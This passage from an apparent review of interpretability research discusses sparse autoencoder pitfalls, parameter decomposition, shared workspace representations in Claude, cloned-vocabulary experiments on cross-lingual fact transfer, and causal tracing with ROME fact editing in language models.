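In the example with three topics, an autoencoder with three latents could recover $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ from the two neurons. In a language model, the correct latents are unknown, so researchers name each latent after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. These names can be unreliable. In a test that Shi and colleagues describe, people looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated coordinates of the language model BERT or random directions. They found a pattern for 80% of the coordinates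 and 82% of the random directions. A better test of a name is to add or remove the latent's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the name implies.

Researchers also choose the number of latents, so it is not a count of the model's features. The largest dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which only about 12 million are ever active.

### Copies and exceptions that the method creates

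Two autoencoder faults are especially easy to mistake for compartments. One is splitting, in which a single feature appears as several narrower latents. For example, Shi and colleagues report that a simple two-way distinction about word order in GPT-2 was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small and mostly separate set of prompts. The autoencoder may have produced this division, even though the latents look like separate copies of one piece of knowledge. In a test on artificial data with only two features, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two. The number of latents is therefore poor evidence of how many copies the model holds.

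Absorption produces false exceptions, where a latent is inactive even though the model represents the feature it tracks. Suppose a model represents both that a word starts with S and that the word is "short". Two active latents, each with a value of 1, add 2 to the sparsity penalty. If the decoder direction for "short" includes the direction for "starts with S", one latent gives the same reconstruction and adds only 1. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" latent that is inactive on "short".

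Researchers found such a latent in Google's Gemma 2 model with two billion weights. Ablating the latent for the word "short" greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter of that word, and no other latent had much effect. But the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the general "starts with S" direction from that latent. The model was using shared knowledge of the letter, and only the dictionary treated "short" as a special case. The Matryoshka design, which requires smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, cut the absorption rate on this task from 0.49 to 0.05.

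Dictionaries also differ depending on the seed, the random numbers used to start their training. The disagreement can be modest. In one comparison of two small dictionaries, 94% of the latents in the first had a close match in the second. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments from 2026 in which the latents that recurred across seeds carried most of the useful information, while the others had weak effects. Training with several seeds and keeping the latents that recur is a sensible precaution, although it won't remove errors that occur in every run.

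Finally, every dictionary leaves a remainder, the part of the activations it does not explain. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. For a Gemma 2 model with nine billion weights, a curve fitted to dictionaries of increasing size levels off with about 19% unexplained, though this is an extrapolation. In the study of subject–verb agreement, removing the remainder from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the remainder is not just noise. A search of the named latents could therefore miss a compartment.

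### How far to trust the dictionaries

Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries of the same size on them. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions. The TopK design recovered 99.9% on the same kind of data. A dictionary can evidently reconstruct activations well while finding almost none of the features, and how many it finds can depend heavily on its design.

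They also trained dictionaries on real models while keeping parts of each dictionary at or near their random starting values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on a test of how well a verbal description predicts a latent's activity, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They did as well as fully trained ones on a test of editing the model's knowledge. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that the learned directions are right.

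Stricter tests do show that dictionaries capture some of what a model has learned. On a model trained to play chess, where researchers know the true state of the board, dictionaries scored 0.48 for coverage of board properties, compared with 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a random network and 0.98 for linear probes. A probe is therefore usually the better starting point for someone who already knows what to look for. Dictionaries are more useful for suggesting features that nobody had thought of, and a variant called a crosscoder can follow one feature through several checkpoints.

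### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights instead. It writes the weights as a sum of components, chosen so that only a few are needed for any one input. For a small example, take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=2\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Given the input (1, 1), the second component outputs zero, so the first produces the entire output. Given (1, −1), the reverse is true. If the network only receives multiples of these two inputs, it has two separate mechanisms, even though every weight belongs to both. Masks like those of Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber would not separate them, because a mask either keeps or removes each weight entirely.

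The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for each input. It uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) judged it impractical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* because it takes too much computation and is too sensitive to its settings.

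The replacement method from Bushnaq and colleagues divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For each input, it learns an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for every piece. It then multiplies each piece by a random number between $g$ and 1 and trains the pieces so that the network's output hardly changes. A piece with an importance of 0 can be kept, removed or scaled down without making a difference. But a mechanism may consist of several pieces in different layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues left grouping them automatically to later work.

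Random removals might never include the one combination that does harm, so the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) searches for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces. The paper applies it to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, the largest decomposed in this way that Shi and colleagues cover. The smallest model in Han and colleagues' study has about 350 times as many weights.

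The decomposition started with 38,912 pieces, of which roughly 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use. That number barely changed when the researchers started with half, double or four times as many pieces, whereas the number of active latents in transcoders grew with the size of the dictionary. (Transcoders are relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate an MLP.) This suggests the new method is less prone to splitting. It also found pieces with recognisable roles in the attention layers. These typically spanned several heads, so searching one head at a time would have divided them.

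The decomposition doesn't yet meet its own standard, because a 320-step search can still find combinations of "unimportant" pieces whose removal changes the output drastically. Shi and colleagues add that no outside group had audited the method. Because the method separates mechanisms by when the network needs them, two mechanisms needed for every input would be hard to tell apart. Training a new model with most of its weights at zero avoids some of these difficulties, but doesn't help with a model that already exists.

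### The same picture from two different networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that networks that answer every question correctly are often still badly organised. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that a network trained towards a fixed goal tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces, each used in a different context, and to mix up functions that ought to be independent. A fractured network might have one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, so a better method learned in calculus wouldn't help with physics. In an entangled image generator, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage behind them.

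The evidence comes from tiny networks that take the position of a pixel and output its colour. Running such a network on every position produces one picture. Each neuron's responses to every possible input also form a picture, so a researcher can see everything the network does, which is impossible with a language model.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which people repeatedly chose images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks behind them. The networks began small and gained neurons and connections. One line of descent ended in a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same thing, and compared that with a network trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Both drew the same image, but their neurons' pictures looked very different. The evolved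 network built the skull from orderly, reusable parts, whereas the trained one was disorganised. When Kumar and colleagues varied the weights, the evolved networks were also much better at producing meaningful variations of the image.

This is strong evidence that networks with the same behaviour can be organised differently inside. Such a network's only output is the picture, so no test of outputs could distinguish the two. The cause of the difference is less clear. The evolved network grew gradually, under human selection and without a fixed target picture, and any of these could matter. Kumar and colleagues don't attribute the disorder to gradient descent specifically, and expect it from other methods that pursue a single fixed goal.

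Kumar and colleagues also looked at one neuron at a time, so functions that separate cleanly along directions combining several neurons would still look entangled in their pictures. Their weight sweeps are better evidence because they change what the network draws. But a change that is messy along one weight might be clean along a combination of weights. Searching the trained network for better directions would help settle whether the functions are really entangled.

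Kumar and colleagues suggest that fracture may also occur in large language models, but the analogy is loose. A network that draws one skull would gain little from learning a general concept of symmetry, while the same concepts recur across varied text, so a model trained on it could gain from reusing them. Fracture can still occur in language models, since Howe and Wingate's models failed to share what they learned across artificial vocabularies. It is less clear how much occurs in models trained on ordinary text, where some evidence suggests a good deal of reuse.

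### A shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found representations in Anthropic's Claude models that many different processes can read. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain's specialised processes work largely in isolation but can share information through a common workspace.

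To find these representations, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the residual stream at a given layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t .$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's last step, which turns activations into token scores, gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Each direction represents the model's disposition to output that token at some point, not necessarily next. Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a time.

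In the most relevant experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, but replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The model then answered each question as if it were about China. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. The parts of the network that store capitals and languages can therefore use the same representation of the country, so knowledge in separate parts need not be isolated.

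Many swaps failed. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the workspace, so some of these processes may use information from outside it. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

The shared representations are a small part of the activations. When Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept in two, the part inside the workspace accounted for 6–7% of the variance. Yet swapping that part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct as much variance as possible could miss such a component.

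Much of what the model does bypasses the workspace. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. It named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The swap didn't change the passage itself, so the model could still have picked up the language from there. A second experiment is harder to explain that way. While continuing a text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the workspace. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65.

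Shi and colleagues point out that Anthropic published these results itself and that the results come from proprietary models, and say they found no replication. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop global workspace theory, write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report changed partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Neither of these outside sources repeats the main swap experiments at scale.

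Gurnee and colleagues show that many processes use a common format, but they don't claim to have found the sealed-off specialised processes that the neuroscientific theory describes. They also don't show how the model stores the knowledge used by the processes that share this format. In the experiment with line lengths, the model may have a single count that it copies into the workspace when a question requires it, or it may have one count for breaking lines and compute another for answering questions. The swaps don't distinguish between these possibilities.

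## The same knowledge stored as separate copies

Gurnee and colleagues' experiment on line lengths did not establish whether the model kept one count or two. Questions like this are hard to answer in a finished language model because nobody knows how often, or in which forms, its training text presented a given piece of knowledge. Several groups have therefore trained models on text in which they control how knowledge is duplicated. In most of these experiments, ordinary training produced largely separate copies, even when the two presentations differed only in the numbers that label their words.

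### A language and its clone

A tokenizer gives each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary a number from 0 to $V-1$. To clone a language, Howe and Wingate make the vocabulary $c$ times as large and replace token $t$ in copy $j$ with

$$t' = t + jV,\qquad j = 0,\dots,c-1.$$

Their $V$ is 16,384. If "harbour" is token 500 in the original, it is token 16,884 in the next copy and 33,268 in the one after that. Each token has its own embedding, the list of values that represents it as input to the network. The embeddings start out random, so nothing initially indicates that 500 and 16,884 are the same word. But all copies have the same grammar, facts and word frequencies, so a model that matched the tokens across copies could apply everything it learned from one copy to all the others.

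Howe and Wingate divided 131 billion tokens of web text evenly among the copies and trained models of six sizes, from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters. They measured the slowdown, the number of training steps a model needs to reach a given loss divided by the number a single-copy model needs. For a model with 42 million parameters and eight copies, the slowdown was 5.0 at a loss of 4.5 nats. Learning eight separate copies might be expected to take eight times as many steps, so the copies may have shared something, although a smaller batch of text per step often slows learning by less than the reduction in batch size.

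More copies also raised the final loss. With one copy, a model of 14.7 million parameters finished at 3.932 nats. The loss was 0.154 nats higher with two copies and about 0.42 nats higher with eight. The eight-copy model therefore typically gave the correct token a probability about a third lower, even though its larger vocabulary had increased its size to 73.4 million parameters. The increases in loss were nearly the same for models with about a billion parameters.

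The penalty comes from having to learn more structure. When the second copy contained random tokens instead of English, the model learned the real English as efficiently as if the second copy did not exist, but it learned English less well when the second copy contained Russian. The network evidently uses its capacity for whatever it can learn to predict, so a second copy of English that it learns separately takes up capacity in the same way as a foreign language.

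An earlier experiment suggests that the even split matters. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained models on English books encoded in two copies of the same vocabulary. When each copy made up half of the text, the second copy did not help: the loss was 3.26 nats, slightly worse than the 3.23 of a model that saw only half of the text in a single vocabulary. When one copy made up 90% of the text, the loss on the rare copy was 3.49 nats, against 3.88 for a model trained on that tenth alone, as if it had twice as much data. The embeddings of matching tokens were also closer together, with an average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of 0.28 instead of 0.02.

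Schäfer and colleagues also found sharing among ten clones that each had a tenth of the text. Their model did better on each clone than a model trained on that tenth alone, though far worse than a model trained on all the text in one vocabulary. Howe and Wingate compare their models only with the second, stricter baseline, so the two results are consistent. For English and French, the benefit of imbalance was smaller and tended to vanish with longer training. Imbalance also didn't make the model's representations of the two languages any better aligned.

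### A solution that training does not find

Two results suggest that the separate copies are avoidable because a transformer can handle several vocabularies well at once. The penalty disappears when every copy starts from identical embeddings, even though training can move them apart. Howe and Wingate also took a model trained on one copy, duplicated its learned embeddings and the corresponding output weights, and continued training on two, four or eight copies. The models needed no more than 2% of the original number of training steps to do as well in every copy as the original had in one.

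For a model that starts from random embeddings, an obvious remedy is to show it how the copies correspond. Howe and Wingate replaced part of the data with translation pairs, in which a passage appears in one copy and then again in another. The second half of each pair is completely predictable from the first, and the models soon learned to predict it. After 60,000 of the million training steps, the loss on the second half was below 0.04 nats, a probability of about 96% for the correct token. It later approached 0.002.

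For most numbers of copies, this hardly helped with ordinary text and sometimes did slight harm. One plausible reason is that a model can translate by using an attention head to find the corresponding word in the first half and a lookup table to convert it to its equivalent in the other copy. The model can learn to do this while still processing each copy with separate mechanisms.

The pairs reduced the loss on ordinary text only when there were eight copies. At about a billion parameters, the penalty for eight copies was 0.35 to 0.44 nats when pairs made up a quarter of the data or less, and 0.19 to 0.24 nats when they made up half or more. With two copies, more pairs increased the loss.

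Weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights towards zero, lowered the threshold. When translation pairs made up three quarters of the data, the improvement began at six copies with strong weight decay. Five copies stayed at about 4.34 nats however strong the weight decay was. Without translation pairs, weight decay made almost no difference.

Howe and Wingate then tried contrastive alignment, which rewards similarity directly. At each step they encoded 32 passages in two copies and averaged each version's activations in a middle layer. A term added to the loss rewarded the model when the averages for a passage's two versions were more similar to each other than to those of the other 31 passages. The extra losses below are in nats, relative to the single-copy model with 14.7 million parameters.

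| Copies | Extra loss, ordinary training | Extra loss, with alignment | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.160 | none |
| 4 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 26% |
| 6 | about 0.37 | 0.063 | 83% |
| 8 | about 0.42 | 0.067 | 84% |

With alignment, a model with eight copies ends up better than one with two. The table shows alignment failing with two copies, but it closed about 43% of the gap when Howe and Wingate compared 512 passages at a time instead of 32. Whether alignment works therefore depends on how strongly it is applied as well as on the number of copies.

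They offer no explanation for the threshold. Limited capacity may be part of the reason, since Schäfer and colleagues suggest that a network learning many languages shares circuits between them because it lacks the capacity for a separate set for each. Weight decay could have a similar effect by penalising redundant weights. But if capacity alone set the threshold, it should be higher in a larger network, and eight copies were still enough at a billion parameters.

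### A yardstick between two extremes

Researchers can also use cloned vocabularies to measure sharing in data that is naturally duplicated, such as two languages or two formats. Howe and Wingate train three models with the same design: one on a single presentation, one on both together in the usual way, and one on both with no tokens in common. If the second model does nearly as well as the first, it shares a great deal between the presentations. If it does only as well as the third, the usual joint training has brought no benefit, and if it does worse than the third, the presentations interfere with each other.

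They applied this to English and Chinese Wikipedia, with models of 87 to 620 million parameters. The jointly trained models stayed close to the separated ones, and the small difference shrank as training continued. This suggests that the two languages shared little early in training. The larger models were trained on far too little text for their size, though, so the experiment doesn't show how the result changes with scale.

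The other test used 15,000 invented people whose birthplaces, employers and other attributes appeared in short biographies, in questions with answers, or in both. A model with 35 million parameters trained only on the biographies completed 83.8% of them correctly. When Howe and Wingate added the questions in the usual way, biography recall fell to 18.8%, compared with 51.5% when the two formats had separate vocabularies. Every model that had seen the questions answered nearly all of them correctly, so the easier format seems to have taken capacity from the harder one.

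Joint training was therefore worse than forced separation, even though both formats contained the same facts. The extra parameters in the separated model's additional embeddings could explain part of its advantage. But they did not help it share facts between formats, since recall from one format to the other was close to zero. The result also suggests that a common vocabulary is not always beneficial, because two formats that use the same tokens can interfere with each other when a network has too little capacity.

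### Counting what one exposure is worth

Loss covers all of a model's predictions, and most of it depends on common words and grammar. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, instead measured whether individual facts learned in one language could be recalled in another. They invented 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks". For each fact, they generated hundreds of short texts in each language, so that the fact would appear in advertisements, forum replies and news items.

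They sorted the facts into 16 groups. Each group appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in one language and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in the other, in every combination. After training, the model answered multiple-choice questions about each fact in both languages. Gaber and colleagues then fitted a linear regression over all the facts,

$$\mathrm{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B,$$

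in which $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of exposures in languages A and B, and $\mathrm{acc}_A$ is the accuracy on questions in A. The coefficient $\beta_A$ is the accuracy gained from one exposure in the same language, and $\beta_B$ is the gain from one exposure in the other. The score for transfer from B to A is

$$100\times\frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}.$$

A score of 100% means that reading a fact in B is as useful as reading it in A, and 0% means that reading it in B is useless.

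For questions in English after training on English and Arabic, the fit gave $\alpha = 0.489$, $\beta_A = 0.000490$ and $\beta_B = 0.00000312$. A thousand English exposures therefore add 49 percentage points to accuracy, and a thousand Arabic exposures add 0.3. The score is 0.00000312 / 0.000490, or 0.64%. Averaging this with the score in the other direction gives the 0.9% in the table. All models have 360 million parameters unless the table gives another size.

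| Languages and treatment | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 1.9% |
| Two clones of English | −2.6% |
| Two clones, 7 billion parameters | −1.5% |
| Two clones, 20% of each embedding tied | 8.6% |
| Two clones, 50% of each embedding tied | 82.7% |
| Two clones, identical starting embeddings | 78.6% |
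| English and Arabic, word-wise translation | 12.6% |
| English and Russian, word-wise translation | 23.3% |

The negative scores are noise around zero, since the measurement has a margin of several points. For the same reason, the rise from 0.9% to 5.9% with scale is weak evidence of an improvement. The failure of the clones is much more informative, because it shows that separate tokens are enough to keep facts apart. Arabic differs from English in script and grammar, and either might have explained the lack of transfer. The clones differ in neither and still shared no facts, even when both contained identical ordinary text.

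To find out how much has to be shared, Gaber and colleagues tied part of each token's embedding to that of its twin, so that training always changed the two together. Transfer rose sharply between 20% and 50% tying. Fully sharing only the most frequent 2% of tokens, which make up half of the running text, also worked, giving a score of 59.9%.

Arabic tokens have no natural English counterparts, so Gaber and colleagues used a dictionary to replace each Arabic word with an English one. The result keeps Arabic word order and grammar, as in "used the boy the small dictionary", and a program can convert it back exactly. This raised the transfer score to 12.6%, but the shared tokens helped only if they meant roughly the same thing in both languages. When the researchers shuffled the dictionary so that the meanings no longer matched, the score fell to 3.0%. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters gave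 −0.3%.

Even so, 12.6% is far from full transfer. The dictionary presumably doesn't contain the invented names, so the conversion would spell them letter by letter, and the result may not match the English spelling. A model could then fail to connect the two names even if it shared everything else. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a similar test with common human names gave only 8.7%, though that test was noisier.

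Another common remedy is to mix languages within a text. When Gaber and colleagues randomly replaced words in the text with their counterparts in the other clone, the transfer score rose to 71.8%. With English and Arabic, the same method gave a score of at most 2.2%. Methods that work on clones may therefore fail on real languages.

### How firm the percentages are

The linear regression assumes that each exposure adds the same amount of accuracy, but the models learned quickly from the first few hundred exposures and slowly after that. Gaber and colleagues also fitted a curve that levels off. It matched the data better and put most conditions in the same order, but its scores were often very different. For English and Arabic, word-wise translation scored 0.49% with the curve and 12.6% with the regression. This means that a thousand Arabic exposures are worth about five English ones by the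 first estimate and 126 by the second. Ordinary training scored 0.15% with the curve, or one or two English exposures per thousand Arabic ones.

They prefer the straight line because the curve's parameters can compensate for each other, which makes the transfer parameter hard to estimate. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make the straight line's percentages accurate. The ranking is more reliable, because when Gaber and colleagues repeatedly resampled the facts and compared both models on the same samples, word-wise translation beat ordinary training by 11.7 points, with a 95% interval from 7.5 to 16.1.

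That interval accounts for variation in the choice of facts but not between training runs, since they trained one model per condition. Howe and Wingate also ran each condition once, except in the biography test, where they used three random seeds. They tried contrastive alignment only on the model with 14.7 million parameters, and in their main experiments the models processed just 64 tokens at a time. Chance is unlikely to explain the main findings, because the trends are steady across numbers of copies and degrees of tying, but the exact position of a threshold is less certain.

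### Similar geometry without correspondence

The clones' embeddings look related even when the clones don't share facts. Suppose "harbour" has the embedding (1, 0) in one copy, "port" has (0.8, 0.6) and "tax" has (0, 1). In the other copy, all three are rotated by 90 degrees, which gives (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). Within each copy, "harbour" is close to "port" and perpendicular to "tax". But each word is perpendicular to its counterpart in the other copy, and "harbour" in the second copy has the same embedding as "tax" in the first. A researcher who compares the distances within each copy will find a perfect match, but a layer that responds to the direction (1, 0) will respond to "harbour" in the first copy and not in the second.

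Gaber and colleagues found something close to this in their 360-million-parameter model. They fitted a linear map, which can stretch as well as rotate, to 80% of the matching token pairs and tested it on the rest. The mapping raised the cosine similarity of matching tokens from 0.012 to 0.560. The model had learned much the same arrangement of English words in each half of the vocabulary, but in a different orientation. The transfer score was −2.6%.

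For comparison, they looked at embeddings from separately trained models. The two halves of one model were no more alike than the vocabularies of two different models, so their resemblance came from learning the same language twice. In the models that did transfer facts, twins were also close together without any mapping, with a similarity of 0.691 after word mixing and 0.939 after identical initialisation.

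Measures that ignore orientation, or that fit a map before comparing, are common, but they can give a high score to two independent copies and so mislead anyone inspecting a model for separate copies. The researcher fits the map, and the model has no equivalent unless something in its weights performs the same conversion. A probe trained on one language and tested unchanged on another is therefore a better check, because it works only if the information lies in the same direction in both.

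Direct comparison also has weaknesses. In Howe and Wingate's models with six copies, strong weight decay and many translation pairs sharply reduced the loss, but the similarity between matching activations in the middle layer showed no clear trend. The copies may have begun to share knowledge in a way that cosine similarity doesn't capture. Injecting a fact into one copy and testing for it in another checks for sharing more directly than either kind of measurement.

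### Why copied embeddings fix the loss but not all the facts

Identical starting embeddings remove the whole loss penalty in one study, but in the other they produce a transfer score of 78.6%, well short of the 99.0% that Gaber and colleagues reached by tying nearly all of each embedding. This is probably partly because the two studies measured different things. Facts that are common on the web appear in every copy's share of the text, so a model can predict them in each copy without transfer. A model that shares grammar and vocabulary across copies but occasionally fails to transfer a rare fact would have almost the same loss as one that never fails.

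Whether a network shares weights between its input and output may matter too. If two twin tokens have identical weights at the output, where the model scores possible next tokens, they always receive the same score. Neither can then have a probability above one half, so the loss is at least 0.69 nats at every position. To avoid this, training has to separate the twins' output weights. Howe and Wingate's models have separate input and output weights, so the input embeddings can stay together while the output weights diverge. The 360-million-parameter model of Gaber and colleagues uses the same weights for both, so separating the outputs also separates the inputs.

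This can't be the full explanation, because the task requires very little separation. When Gaber and colleagues left one of the 960 embedding values free to differ between twins, the model could tell the copies apart and still transferred facts almost perfectly. When the twins started with identical values and none were tied, training moved them further apart than the task required. Gaber and colleagues also used a much higher peak learning rate than Howe and Wingate, which gives embeddings more opportunity to drift.

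Nobody has run both measurements on the same model. Injecting invented facts into Howe and Wingate's copied-embedding models would show whether those models transfer facts fully or only appear to because loss is too coarse to detect incomplete transfer. Until someone runs that test, a normal loss is poor evidence that a model has a single copy of each fact.

### Tests on large models

All the controlled experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters. For larger models, researchers have to rely on facts that probably appeared in only one language. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote 384 questions about Wikipedia articles that exist in just one of 12 languages, then translated the questions into the other 11. For example, Germans know who usually dubs Brad Pitt, but little text in other languages mentions it.

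The benchmark has two scores. Overall success is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in both the source and target languages. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in the target language. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model overall in early 2025, scored 41.6% on overall success and 65.0% on transfer. In a family of Qwen models, transfer largely levelled off at about 14 billion parameters, while larger models kept learning more facts in the source language.

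The transfer score of 65% can't be compared directly with the single-digit scores of Gaber and colleagues, because the two measure different things. ECLeKTic counts correct answers after full training, and Goldman and colleagues can only assume that the fact was scarce in the other languages, since a model may have read it in a translated news story. Large models also learn from very uneven mixtures of languages, while Gaber and colleagues used equal halves, and the clone experiments suggest that an uneven mixture can encourage sharing.

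Newer models answer more questions correctly, but the gap between languages has not clearly narrowed. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) reports an accuracy of 44.5% in target languages and a transfer gap of 6.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 60.5% and 8.0 points for Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between the two gaps is within the margin of error. When Gemini 3 Flash did only minimal reasoning before answering, its gap grew to 13.4 points.

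That last result suggests that the model sometimes stores a fact but fails to retrieve it, because extra reasoning can't supply a fact the model never stored. Hints also help. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash the title of the source article in its original language, the model's transfer score rose from 62.3% to 75.8%. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) found that a difference in script was the best predictor of failure, ahead of differences in language or language family. Supplying the key names in their original script helped most with questions that crossed scripts. This fits the finding that separate tokens keep facts apart, and it suggests that names are one source of the failures.

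The scores contain some noise because another language model grades the answers. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) avoids this by using the roughly 18% of ECLeKTic questions whose answer is a year, which a program can check exactly.

Success on such a test doesn't prove that the model has a single record of the fact. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) edited facts in open models with about 7 billion parameters. They changed a model's weights so that it gave a chosen wrong answer in one language, then checked whether it gave the same wrong answer in others. In the multilingual model BLOOM, a fact the model could recall in one language was also available in a language with a different script 36% of the time on average, but an edit carried over only 8.4% of the time.

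Much of the agreement between languages may therefore come from separate records that happen to match. But an edit can change how the model gets from an English question to a fact without changing the stored fact, so the 8.4% could understate how much the languages share. Ifergan and colleagues found similar patterns with three editing methods, which makes a quirk of one method less likely but doesn't rule out a weakness common to all three.

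## Where a fact is stored and which questions can reach it

It is hard to tell whether Ifergan and colleagues' edits changed the stored facts themselves unless we know where those facts are. Attempts to locate single facts have had mixed success, but they have shown that a model can answer wrongly either because its weights don't contain the fact or because they contain it in a form that the question doesn't retrieve.

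### Tracing a fact to a layer

Causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, damages a prompt and then looks for the activations that repair it. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally and record its activations. It answers "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
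3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activations at one token and one layer.

The effect of restoring a state is how much this raises the probability of "Seattle" compared with the noisy run. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention heads in later layers then copy the result to the end of the prompt.

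They tested this by writing new facts into a single layer. Their editing method, ROME, treats one of the MLP's weight matrices, $W$, as a lookup table. It turns a key $k$, computed from the subject's name, into a value $Wk$ that carries the subject's properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

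Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and using its inverse reduces the change along the directions those keys use most. On 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time.

Dai and colleagues looked for smaller units, individual "knowledge neurons", and checked them by raising or lowering their activity to see whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly. Such checks show that changing a component changes the answer, but not that changing another component would work less well, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*.

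### Editing works in the wrong layers too

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each of them at nine different layers. If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, edits should work best at that layer. At layer 6, the default for the editing method ROME on this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

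One reason is that ROME works almost anywhere. Its average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where a fact was stored. The usual edits, which change layers 4–9, succeed even though tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20. An edit may add a new association that outweighs the old one. If so, the 8.4% of edits that carried over between languages in Ifergan and colleagues' experiment are evidence of how far a new association spreads, but much weaker evidence of whether the original fact had one record or several.

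Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. When they designed the edit to resemble the tracing procedure, tracing results were related to the edit's success, but the choice of layer still predicted success better.

Edits also spread less widely than a change of belief would. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that ROME can make GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, but its edits carry over poorly to symmetric and synonymous statements. According to the paper, the edits change "patterns of token expression" rather than factual knowledge.

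The broad outline of Meng and colleagues' account has held up better than the attempt to assign each fact to a layer. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises the current picture in three steps. Early attention gathers the parts of a name at its last token, MLPs use the result to look up what the model has stored about that person, and late attention selects the property requested in the prompt. Recall can therefore fail because the model did not attach the fact to the name, or because the prompt does not trigger the selection.

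### What the model attaches a fact to

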